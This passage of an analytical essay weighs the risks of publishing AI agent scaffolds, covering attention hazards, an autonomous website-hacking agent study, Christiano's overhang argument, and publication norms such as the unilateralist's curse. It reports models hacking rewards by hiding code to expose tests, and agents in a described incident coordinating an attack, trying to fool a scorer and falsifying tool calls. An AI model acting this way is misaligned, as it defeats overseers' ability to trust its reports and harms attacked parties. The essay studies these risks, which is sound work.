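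In the model of the wait, a publication that starts a new line of work two months early moves the field ahead by about three days. If one published agent in ten thousand becomes famous enough to do this, fame moves the field ahead by an average of about 26 seconds per agent, compared with 86 minutes from the script's direct effect. Fame would matter more than the direct effect only if the hobbyist's agent had more than about a 2% chance of becoming that famous.

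Some experiments are more likely than others to draw wide attention. Nakajima's script had a catchy name and appeared just after a major model release, and OpenClaw was easy to install and use. A large following, a talk at a major conference, or a claim to be the first to do something can also help. An author knows about most of these advantages before publishing, and they have little to do with whether the idea is new. A well-known researcher who packages an old trick for one-command installation may reach more people than a hobbyist who posts a better trick.

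Nakajima's case also shows the limits of such a forecast, because he didn't yet understand what he had built when he posted it. But for most authors, by far the most likely outcome is that almost nobody reads the code.

### Whether benchmarks matter more than scaffolds

The *Numberwang* team had worried about speeding up AI. *Numberwang* tested eleven language models on discovering hidden rules about lists of numbers. There were ten rules, such as that a list must contain an odd number of odd numbers. For each rule, a model saw three lists that followed it, then tested its guesses by proposing five more lists at a time, for up to nineteen rounds. Four models discovered none of the rules, five discovered one, OpenAI's o1-preview discovered three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet discovered four. Models failed mostly because they tried to confirm their guesses instead of trying to refute them.

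Better prompts and a scaffold might have raised these scores. The team spent about seven hours on the prompt but did not try a scaffold, and said it had tried to err on the side of caution. To measure what a model can do, researchers need to get its best performance, but learning how to do that may advance the ability they are worried about.

A commenter on the post argued that this caution was misdirected, because a benchmark, or a striking result on one, advances capabilities much more than a simple scaffold that does well on it. The commenter gave the example of Sakana AI, a Japanese company that had built a system for writing scientific papers automatically. The commenter thought its scaffold mattered less than the common knowledge it created that language models could, in a limited way, do science from start to finish. Similarly, high scores on the ARC-AGI and FrontierMath benchmarks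 had suggested that OpenAI was right to let models reason for longer, and the commenter expected many people who had doubted this to change their plans. The commenter thought only an exceptionally gifted scaffold designer could do as much harm with a scaffold as with the benchmark it was for.

A different commenter objected to the experiment itself, arguing that benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had helped teams boast about their systems and raise money, and that a new one would do the same. The post's author replied that this objection would rule out measuring AI systems at all, and that without measurement nobody can tell what safety precautions the systems need. The commenter had no general answer, but asked how to design a benchmark that is useless for boasting.

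There is decent evidence that published scores influence what people work on. Step-by-step prompting became a standard technique only after convincing measurements appeared, and OpenAI published its advice on settings after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. The *Numberwang* team had avoided scaffolds, but its weak published scores prompted readers to suggest them. One reader thought that decent prompting and tools would let a Claude model discover at least 70% of the rules, and planned to try. Another proposed a scaffold that would respond to each answer, such as by pointing out that the model had offered only one hypothesis.

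The general claim is less secure. *Numberwang* was also a benchmark with results, and hardly anyone took up its code. BabyAGI spread without a benchmark score. Sakana's scaffold produced the result that made the company's point, so it is hard to credit the result alone. The commenter also recognised that much depends on whether the large laboratories already have equally good benchmarks. If they do, they learn little from a public one, though it may still influence investors and smaller teams. The better generalisation is that surprising, easily understood results attract effort, whatever kind of publication they appear in.

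These concerns mostly don't apply to the hobbyist's script. It runs on an existing benchmark, so it gives nobody a new target, and a four-point gain is not surprising. The post's title may matter more than the code. "A simple trick that makes any agent smarter" would attract more people than the finding deserves. Stating the gain with its confidence interval would be more accurate and attract less attention.

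### When the task itself is an attack

The attention argument is more serious when the agent's task is harmful. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that tried to break into websites without knowing their weaknesses in advance. They tested it on fifteen kinds of weakness in sealed-off copies of realistic sites, with five attempts at each and ten minutes per attempt. With GPT-4, the agent succeeded at least once on eleven of the fifteen (73.3%), and 42.7% of single attempts succeeded. The team also ran it on about fifty real sites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained, and found a weakness in one site, which held no personal information.

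The paper describes the overall design, the tools, the categories of weakness, the success rates and the cost. It also says that such an agent can be built with standard software in as few as 85 lines of code. Fang and colleagues withheld the code, the full prompt, the six public documents the agent consulted and the detailed attack steps, but offered details to researchers on request. They informed OpenAI before publication. They likened this approach to the usual practice in computer security, where researchers describe a method in general and hold back the instructions so that others have time to fix the problem.

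Of the four kinds of knowledge, the team published the principle and the proof, and withheld the working recipe and the tuned version. The principle and the proof carry most of the attention hazard. Readers learned that the attack was possible, which model could do it and which could not, and that a successful attempt cost about $9.81, compared with the team's rough estimate of $80 for a human expert. This comparison is as useful to criminals deciding whether to attack as it is to companies deciding how much to spend on defence. Bostrom foresaw that the better defenders become at identifying the worst vulnerabilities, the more an attacker can learn from their conclusions.

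How much withholding the rest achieved depends on how much the scaffold added, and the paper contains evidence for both sides. When the team removed the documents and the detailed prompt but kept the tools, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73% to 13%, or two weaknesses out of fifteen. Removing either one alone made the agent fail on all the hardest tasks. Most programming scaffolds have improved far less on a plain loop, so this result supports METR's warning that there may be more room for easy improvements on dangerous tasks. On this evidence, the withheld prompt and documents were a valuable part of the work.

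The model mattered just as much. With GPT-3.5, the agent succeeded on one weakness, and with eight openly available models it succeeded on none, mostly because they could not use the tools properly or adapt to what they found. The agent's success therefore depended on combining GPT-4 with a scaffold that gave it a good prompt and something to read. Fifteen tasks are too few to measure each part's contribution more precisely. The team also didn't compare the agent with the automated scanners that security testers already use, so the result doesn't show how much the agent added to an attacker's existing options.

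The answer also depends on the attacker's skill. The documents came from the public internet, and the paper summarises the prompt as general advice to be creative, persist with promising approaches and try new ones after a failure, so an experienced intruder could probably have assembled something similar within days. Nonlinear's notes warn against considering only skilled attackers, because a typical criminal "is no mastermind" and may pick up an idea that he would never have had. Withholding the runnable version was an obstacle for someone like that, at least for a time.

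That obstacle has shrunk as models have improved. Fang and colleagues expected open models to become capable of such attacks with further tuning. By February 2026, four of the six agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues ran on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. These agents could run commands, manage files and handle email, though often unreliably. The downloadable models in Dan and colleagues' tests solved most of the software repair tasks. Neither study measured attacks on websites, and in one test by Shapira and colleagues an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. But open models' inability to use tools, which protected website owners from them in 2024, has largely gone, and developers now train models to do much of the planning that the withheld prompt had to supply.

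An author who publishes an attack agent can't judge it only by what it does on the day of release. The same code may fail with every free model this year and work with one next year, and by then the author can't take it back.

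## Whether speeding up AI agents slightly does harm

Premise 4 is that a speed-up as small as the hobbyist's does negligible harm. This could be true because the speed-up is tiny, or because faster progress on agents isn't harmful on balance. Christiano argued for something close to the second reason in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He thought agents were a safer route to powerful AI than the alternatives, and that early work on them would slow progress later, when time would be more valuable.

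### Agents made of readable steps

A developer who wants a more capable AI system can train a stronger model or write a better scaffold for an existing one. Christiano argued that, at any given level of ability, the world is safer if more of that ability comes from the scaffold. His main worry was end-to-end optimisation, in which training adjusts a model until its final results are good, without anyone designing or necessarily understanding the steps in between. A scaffold splits the work into smaller tasks that people can understand and passes readable text between them.

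Christiano wrote that when a program like AutoGPT pursues a goal, the model chooses each action by predicting what a person would approve of, so it would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score. Scores encourage reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that earns points for passing tests might edit the tests. He thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

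A good scaffold also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. Christiano expected this to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims, because he linked that risk to the complexity of the model trained end to end.

By this reasoning, the hobbyist's script might be slightly good for safety, because its four points come from prompts. But Christiano accepted that better agents also attract money to AI in general, including stronger models. He was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety, and he strongly discouraged anyone from making that their project because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

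### A day now and a day later

Christiano's other argument is about overhang, the ability that existing models could show with a little more work on how they are used. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, a small investment later could suddenly make AI systems much more capable. Early work on agents uses up the easy improvements, leaving fewer to be made suddenly later.

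Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. At his central guess, powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner. But he guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and often much more. By then, researchers could study failures in systems much like the dangerous ones, and governments seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do.

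If *g* is the number of days given back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then:

net effect of one day's speed-up = *g* × *v* − 1

The result is in days of present value, and a negative number means a loss.

| Days given back (*g*) | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Under Christiano's central guesses, the gains and losses from speeding up agents cancel out. If a later day is worth two earlier ones, the ends of his range run from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days for each day of speedup. For the 86 minutes estimated for the hobbyist's script, the range is from a loss of 86 minutes to a gain of about 69. Christiano said he was ambivalent about speeding up agents, but tentatively guessed that it was positive overall once he included the safety of readable steps.

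Christiano's footnotes narrow the argument further. The amount given back can be negative, and it must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the outcome forward by exactly a day. Speeding up an area is likely to give back much only if the area has had little investment so far and can expand easily later. He thought agents were an unusually good example and computing hardware a bad one. He considered acceleration in general "negative in expectation" even in 2023, because society had begun to invest much more in adapting to AI and companies were already scaling up very quickly.

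### What better understanding is worth

Christiano's wild guess was that sharing information about what AI systems can do has benefits five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. A company that underestimates its model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments may also react too late. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

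He gave several reasons to expect less harm than benefit. The people advancing AI were already running short of computing power and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would speed them up less and less. They also knew the models well from using them, whereas policymakers and the public had more to learn from published results.

If the harm from acceleration is 1, this guess puts the net benefit of sharing at 4 to 9. But the ratio depends on who learns something. The hobbyist's four points would mostly interest other people who build agents, and they are the readers most likely to speed up agent development. Transcripts that show an agent deleting the wrong files, or reporting success when it has failed, would be more useful to outsiders.

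Someone can accept this argument and still reject the claim that agents are safe. A commenter on the post took roughly that position, and Christiano agreed that either argument was enough to justify sharing. The commenter also worried that AI companies might compete for the best published results, and suggested publishing only the highest score any model achieved on each task. That would show the public what AI can do without ranking the companies.

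### The objection from end-to-end training

The most important objection in the comments was that agents' reasoning would not stay readable. The commenter expected the fastest route to capable agents to be more end-to-end reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. People would still call the results language model agents, but the models would do more of their planning internally, and their written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to what they were doing. The commenter considered this one of the least safe ways to build AI, but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

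The commenter also doubted that splitting work between sub-processes helped at all, since AutoGPT did not really work and good prompting seemed to do just as well. Another reader pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its developers removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that several mattered. The commenter accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve the same problem mainly with more training.

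Christiano replied that end-to-end optimisation would probably make only a marginal difference to agents' performance. He expected step-by-step reasoning and tool use to give models a growing advantage over answering immediately. He also predicted that even models trained by reinforcement learning would keep using tools made for people and steps that at least looked understandable. He favoured a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement, without waiting to see whether the step leads to a good result.

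Another reader thought commercial pressure would defeat any such restraint. Once agents could compete with human workers, developers would train the underlying model on the agents' output, and the safety benefits of readable steps would disappear.

One objection to the overhang argument is that work on agents today also teaches people how to build them, so they could put the next, stronger model to use sooner. This would reduce the time regained later, and perhaps even cause a further loss of time. Another reader noted that the argument assumes the next jump in ability won't be catastrophic, since no time could be regained after a catastrophe.

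### Readable steps and reward hacking in 2026

The commenter was largely right about training. Developers now use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, so less of the planning depends on the scaffold. Christiano was right that the steps would still look understandable, since these models mostly reason in words and use ordinary tools such as the command line. People still disagree about how much reasoning models do without writing it down. In a later exchange under Christiano's post, one reader cited experiments in which models did badly when they had to combine several facts without writing anything down. The original commenter replied that models answer all but the hardest questions without visible reasoning.

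Christiano's hope that reward hacking would come late now looks much less plausible. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct loop and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested that way. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

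The cheating made the measurement almost useless. If cheating counts as failure, Sol has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards the attempts with cheating, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour and admitted to cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for the model, according to R&D World.

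METR's loop recorded every command as text and reward hacking still occurred, which is evidence against the idea that a readable scaffold prevents it. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that readable steps help people notice it. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it. It credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since punishing bad thoughts could teach a model to hide them. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

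The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much more serious case. OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which couldn't be solved in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how to fool the automated scorer.

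The agents' written reasoning was readable and showed that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. But in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this technique, but could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

Reading the record was also difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, used about $400,000 worth of model calls, and had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Readable steps therefore protect people only if a person or a reliable program reads them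 in time.

Christiano's argument also assumed that people would design the connections between an agent's parts. In this incident, the agents improvised their own message board. Combining many agents made them both more capable and more dangerous, and together they did things that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent could have done.

Nobody has established that reinforcement learning caused this behaviour, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among METR's open questions whether anyone can trace such misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. The impossible tasks and the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer also contributed.

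None of this refutes Christiano's claim that a system is safer if more of its ability comes from the scaffold and less from end-to-end training. But developers use both. A hobbyist in 2026 adds a scaffold to a model that a company has already trained heavily by reinforcement learning, and the company won't train its next model any less because of that scaffold. Most of the safety benefit Christiano hoped for is therefore missing, although a hobbyist's transcripts could still help people understand reward hacking. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, and even a small experiment could test that.

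### How much overhang is left

Agents used to receive little investment, but Anthropic and OpenAI now sell them as major products, and the popular open-source ones have many contributors. By Christiano's reasoning, speeding up AI by a day through better agents should therefore slow later progress less than it would have in 2023.

It is uncertain how large an overhang of unused ability remains in AI models. In a forum discussion after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, one participant argued that reinforcement learning had already drawn out most of the abilities that were easy to reach, at least on tasks like those used in training. People might see what models would otherwise do 6 to 12 months later if they spent far more computing power on each task, but the cost would be impractical. Others thought there was much more room for improvement on tasks that companies had worked on less, such as browsing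 the web through a graphical interface or running a small shop. Another participant thought people consistently underestimated the overhang, and that even an hour spent learning to write better prompts could still improve results greatly.

Measurements of scaffolds fit both views. Claude Code and Codex did not clearly outperform simpler scaffolds in METR's test, which suggests little overhang in ordinary software tasks. Yet changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If there is little overhang, a script can add little, and the hobbyist can rely on premise 2. If there is a lot, a good script could speed up agents noticeably, but it would also use up more of the improvements that might otherwise arrive all at once later.

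Slower progress later tends to limit the harm from speeding up agents now, but only if people have time to benefit from it. If the most dangerous systems are a year away, they will have little time to do so.

### The case against any acceleration

Opponents of acceleration argue that researchers need every day they can get before AI becomes too powerful to control. By late 2026, this view had support inside the industry. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

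Amodei's reasoning supports Christiano's view that time is worth more later. Amodei described current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In remarks reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he wrote that he had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks.

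But if Amodei is right, the valuable later days have begun. A speed-up in 2023 might have exchanged a less valuable day for part of a more valuable one, but a speed-up in 2026 uses up a day that is already valuable. Suppose it gives back 0.2 days later for each day it uses up now, and a later day is worth 1.5 times as much. Each day of speed-up then loses the equivalent of 0.7 present days. These values are illustrative, but both changes follow from Christiano's own reasoning, unless the value of time is still rising as steeply as he expected.

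The loss could be larger if AI systems help build their successors, because a better agent might then speed up the research that produces better models. Amodei cited early signs of this as one of his two reasons for slowing down; the other was the attack on Hugging Face. He had already written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

If this feedback is strong, a day gained now could take away another half-day later. In the formula, *g* would be −0.5, and if a later day is worth two days now, the total loss would be two days. Christiano disagreed with the argument that momentum makes early acceleration worse, based on his reading of the previous ten years. He also thought that AI doing much of the research would make later time more valuable but harder to regain, and that these two effects would cancel out.

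The evidence for strong feedback was still mixed in mid-2026. METR did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but its measurements were so uncertain that it based this partly on OpenAI's benchmark results and the general trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the family's three models reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. Partial automation can still speed up research, but an outside script matters less if the laboratories already have better agents.

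Some people think Amodei's proposals fall far short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, which would probably depend on international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticises Anthropic's promise, made in November, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

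Fourteen days is about 230 times as long as 86 minutes, and one company's decision can affect the pace of AI far more than a hobbyist can. The comparison is rough, because a company can continue its research without its newest model. And someone who thinks two weeks is too little will still want to avoid losing more time, which is close to Leake's view that a small effect is no excuse.

### When a small speed-up is not negligible

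A tiny speed-up could still do serious harm if enough is at stake. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut five percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and every minute of that year were equally useful. Losing 86 minutes would then raise the chance by about 1 in 120,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 65,000 lives.

This number is not an estimate of the effect of the hobbyist's script, because the 86 minutes are a high estimate and the five percentage points are only an illustration. But the calculation shows that "only 86 minutes" is not enough to establish premise 4. The premise also needs a claim about how much good the lost time would have done, or a reason to think that the speed-up makes up for most of that loss.

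The benefits of speeding up AI scale in the same way. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent a third of these deaths, getting it 86 minutes earlier would save more than 3,000 people. Counting only people alive today, speeding up AI does harm on balance if an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

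### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of the dispute over premise 4 is about facts. Experiments could test whether models' written reasoning stays faithful as developers train them harder, and whether better scaffolds reduce or increase the demand for stronger models. The amount of risk that an extra month of safety research removes is much harder to measure. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly on this point, since Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He is also sceptical of companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. Years earlier, when Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, the forum essay *AGI in sight* listed a similar argument against slowing down among those its authors had heard repeatedly.

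Someone who wants democracies to stay ahead in AI might welcome faster progress at an American company, but that is a poor argument for publishing a script, because developers in every country can download it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants democracies to stay ahead, but emphasises that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

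People who agreed on the facts would still disagree about how much weight to give future generations. The break-even point of a quarter of a percentage point counts only people alive now. Someone who cares a lot about future generations would accept a long delay in new medicines for a far smaller reduction in risk, but someone who thinks we owe more to people who are ill now might not.

People also disagree about whether it is acceptable to gamble on behalf of others. At Christiano's central values, speeding up agents by a day does no net harm on average, but the plausible results range from clear harm to clear benefit. Some people would therefore decide on other grounds, such as what others could learn from the transcripts. Others would hold back from publishing because any harm would fall on strangers who had not agreed to the risk.

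## Who should decide, and what publication norms exist

Strangers who would bear the risk of a published agent have no say in whether it is published. In practice the author decides alone, because one person can post code in a few minutes. When many people can each decide alone, harmful releases happen too often, even if every author is careful and means well.

### Ten people and one release

Suppose ten people have each built the same harmful agent, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and nobody can take back the code once others have copied it.

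Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. For *N* people who each go wrong with probability *p*:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The most optimistic person ends up deciding, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated most. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and expected a few rabbits to do little harm.

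The 65% depends on the ten people making their mistakes independently. If they read the same forum and share its opinions, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of a release will be closer to 10%.

It also matters how harmful the release is. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error, and people publish if their estimate is above zero. The table applies this to ten people whose errors follow a bell curve. Values are in units of the typical error (one standard deviation), and the average loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that the release happens.

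| True value of the release | Chance that one person misjudges it | Chance that at least one of ten publishes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46% | 99.8% | 0.10 |
| −1 | 16% | 82% | 0.82 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.04 |

Somebody nearly always publishes a slightly harmful agent, but it does little damage, and hardly anybody misjudges a terrible one. The curse does the most damage between these extremes, when the harm is serious but one person in six fails to see it. The hobbyist's sixty-line script probably belongs in the first row, if it is harmful at all. An agent that breaks into websites could belong in the second, because sensible people disagree about whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more.

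### Thresholds, votes and vetoes

One remedy is for each author to demand a wider margin of safety. An author's decision to publish matters most when everyone else with the same idea has decided against it, so each author should imagine that this has happened and ask whether the release still looks worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the caution required in a simple case where people's errors are as large as the real differences between releases. If two people could publish, each should do so only if the release's estimated value is at least 0.54 times the typical error. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 times the typical error. They concede that few people could make such a calculation in practice.

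Letting a group decide is easier, because members can keep their own views on the release as long as they follow the group's decision. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote is better because it also evens out individual mistakes. If the ten people in the example voted and needed six votes to publish, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. When a vote is impossible, an author can try to predict the result and act on it.

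A hobbyist usually doesn't know who the other nine authors are, but can still ask two people for an opinion. Suppose each of the ten authors did this and followed the majority view among the three people, including themselves. If everyone's mistakes were independent, each author would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the chance of any release would fall to 25%. Friends tend to think alike, so the real improvement would be smaller.

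Asking more people and stopping if any of them objects creates the opposite problem, because the decision then rests with the most pessimistic person instead of the most optimistic. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful release harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

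### When the information is already public

The unilateralist's curse applies to the first release of an idea, because a later author who misjudges the risk cannot release it again. Once the idea is public, the only question is what another publication would add. The principle and most of the method behind the hobbyist's script are already public, so the curse applies mainly to the score and the transcripts.

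Biosecurity researchers have had to decide when it is safe to repeat public information. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) judge information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. They argue that sharing easily discovered information is fairly safe if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, because those people probably have it or could find it. Sharing the same information can be risky if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it themselves.

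*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* is stricter. It argues that each citation of a public hazard may seem almost harmless, but that together the citations make dangerous technical details easy for anyone to find, so it deliberately omits citations in one passage. This precaution is sensible for instructions that someone could use to cause a pandemic, but much less convincing for a prompt that asks a model to make a plan, because citing the prompt would not lead anyone to dangerous details.

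With AI agent experiments, other developers' silence is also harder to interpret than the model implies. The advice to imagine that everyone else decided against publishing treats their silence as a warning, and sometimes it is one. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, assumed correctly that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell nobody. But if a hundred developers have tried self-criticism prompts and published nothing, most of them probably got a dull result or had no time to write it up, so a hobbyist can treat their silence as only weak evidence of danger.

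### What deference can cost

The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to any general rule of deferring to others. It argues that people already have strong reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty to friends and fear of punishment, and that such a rule would make it even harder to find better ways of doing things. The essay lists people who did a lot of good by acting against prevailing opinion, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that those who call for restraint should name specific harms.

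Bostrom and colleagues had raised much of this objection themselves. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders as well as those able to act. They also think that scientists in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority but now win prizes for being first, so the curse may be a bigger problem in science than it was.

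One reader of the essay pointed out that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. That was hardly true of the officials whose conduct the leaked papers revealed. Another argued that history is a poor guide because someone else would soon have invented the machine gun anyway, whereas a future invention might leave no chance to recover.

Withholding research details as a precaution has backfired in biology. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. The hazard seems to have been smaller than feared, and secrecy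 made that harder to discover. Similarly, if the hobbyist publishes the four-point gain but keeps the code private, nobody else can check whether the gain was luck.

### A question on LessWrong

*Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards* describes a hobbyist who tried to consult other people before publishing, as is recommended for avoiding the unilateralist's curse. The hobbyist had written a program that generates cause-and-effect diagrams in a format that language models can read, along with questions that test whether a model can reason about them. Although this was a test rather than an agent, the hobbyist saw a general way it might help people build more capable models, and asked LessWrong whether publishing it would be dangerous.

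The poster reported getting downvotes without comments or private messages. A downvote might mean that the project was dangerous, mistaken or merely annoying, and the poster couldn't tell which. The post made three proposals in order of preference:

1. People who believe they can judge such hazards should offer to review projects privately and give a clear answer.
2. If nobody will do that, people should publish and debate guidelines that authors can use to assess their own work.
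3. If there are no guidelines either, people should answer requests for advice explicitly, and should not vote them down without giving a reason.

The poster also argued that anyone who wants authors to defer to the group has a duty to explain the group's judgement to them. If this second post also got no answer, the poster would stop asking and decide alone. This is a serious practical problem for a norm of deference, because careful authors are the ones who ask first, and they learn not to ask again when the response is unhelpful.

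Each proposal has a weakness. Private review requires somebody to read many harmless scripts, and a single reviewer can be wrong too. Guidelines take less work, but if each author applies them alone, the most optimistic author still decides what gets published. Explicit advice helps the author most, but a public comment that explains exactly why a project is dangerous may spread the dangerous part, which a private message avoids.

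The replies were friendlier than the poster had feared. One person noted that the original question had been posted only a few hours earlier, on a weekend, and had 10 points from five votes. Another advised paying more attention to comments than to votes, because it is almost impossible to tell from votes which part of a post people disliked. The same commenter thought people usually called something an infohazard because they feared others' freedom or abilities. The commenter also found the project neat and wanted to read more.

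The commenter who replied in most detail agreed with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, that researchers should ideally circulate such work within a large but closed group. The commenter thought that without such a group, publishing on LessWrong was plausibly better than not doing the work. The commenter also suggested a disclaimer asking readers not to use the work to make AI more capable. This would show where the author stood, but might also convince some readers that the work was more powerful than it was. The poster liked the idea of a closed group, but said a complete hobbyist wouldn't know about one even if it existed.

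### Circulating work privately

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares wanted researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to keep findings private if those findings could significantly advance what the best systems can do. He favoured a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance AI capabilities. He accepted that secrecy would slow research, and guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings and would suffer if it closed too early.

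Soares thought it much more important to keep direct work on capabilities private, and improving an agent is that kind of work. But a four-point gain over a plain loop does not meet his condition that the work be a significant advance.

A commenter thought Soares underestimated the harm of secrecy because he pictured progress as coming from a few big insights. In the commenter's view, interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then inspect their models fairly easily. The same reasoning applies to popular agents such as OpenClaw. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* adds that researchers check and explain their findings more carefully when they know others will read them.

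A closed network also excludes most people who build small agents, because members have to trust one another and a stranger with a sixty-line script has no track record to earn that trust. Another commenter worried that if those who fear the consequences keep their work private, people who see no danger in sharing may build the fastest-improving systems.

*Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes a more modest norm, which is to keep information private if the person who shared it thinks its spread would be dangerous, even if the recipient disagrees. This makes it safer for people to consult each other, and a hobbyist who asks two friends for advice could reasonably expect them to follow this norm. It does not cover what authors should do with their own findings.

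### GPT-2 in four stages

The best-known attempt at a cautious release in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. The company withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It published the smallest version (124 million parameters) with the announcement, a medium one in May, a large one in August and the full model (1.558 billion parameters) in November.

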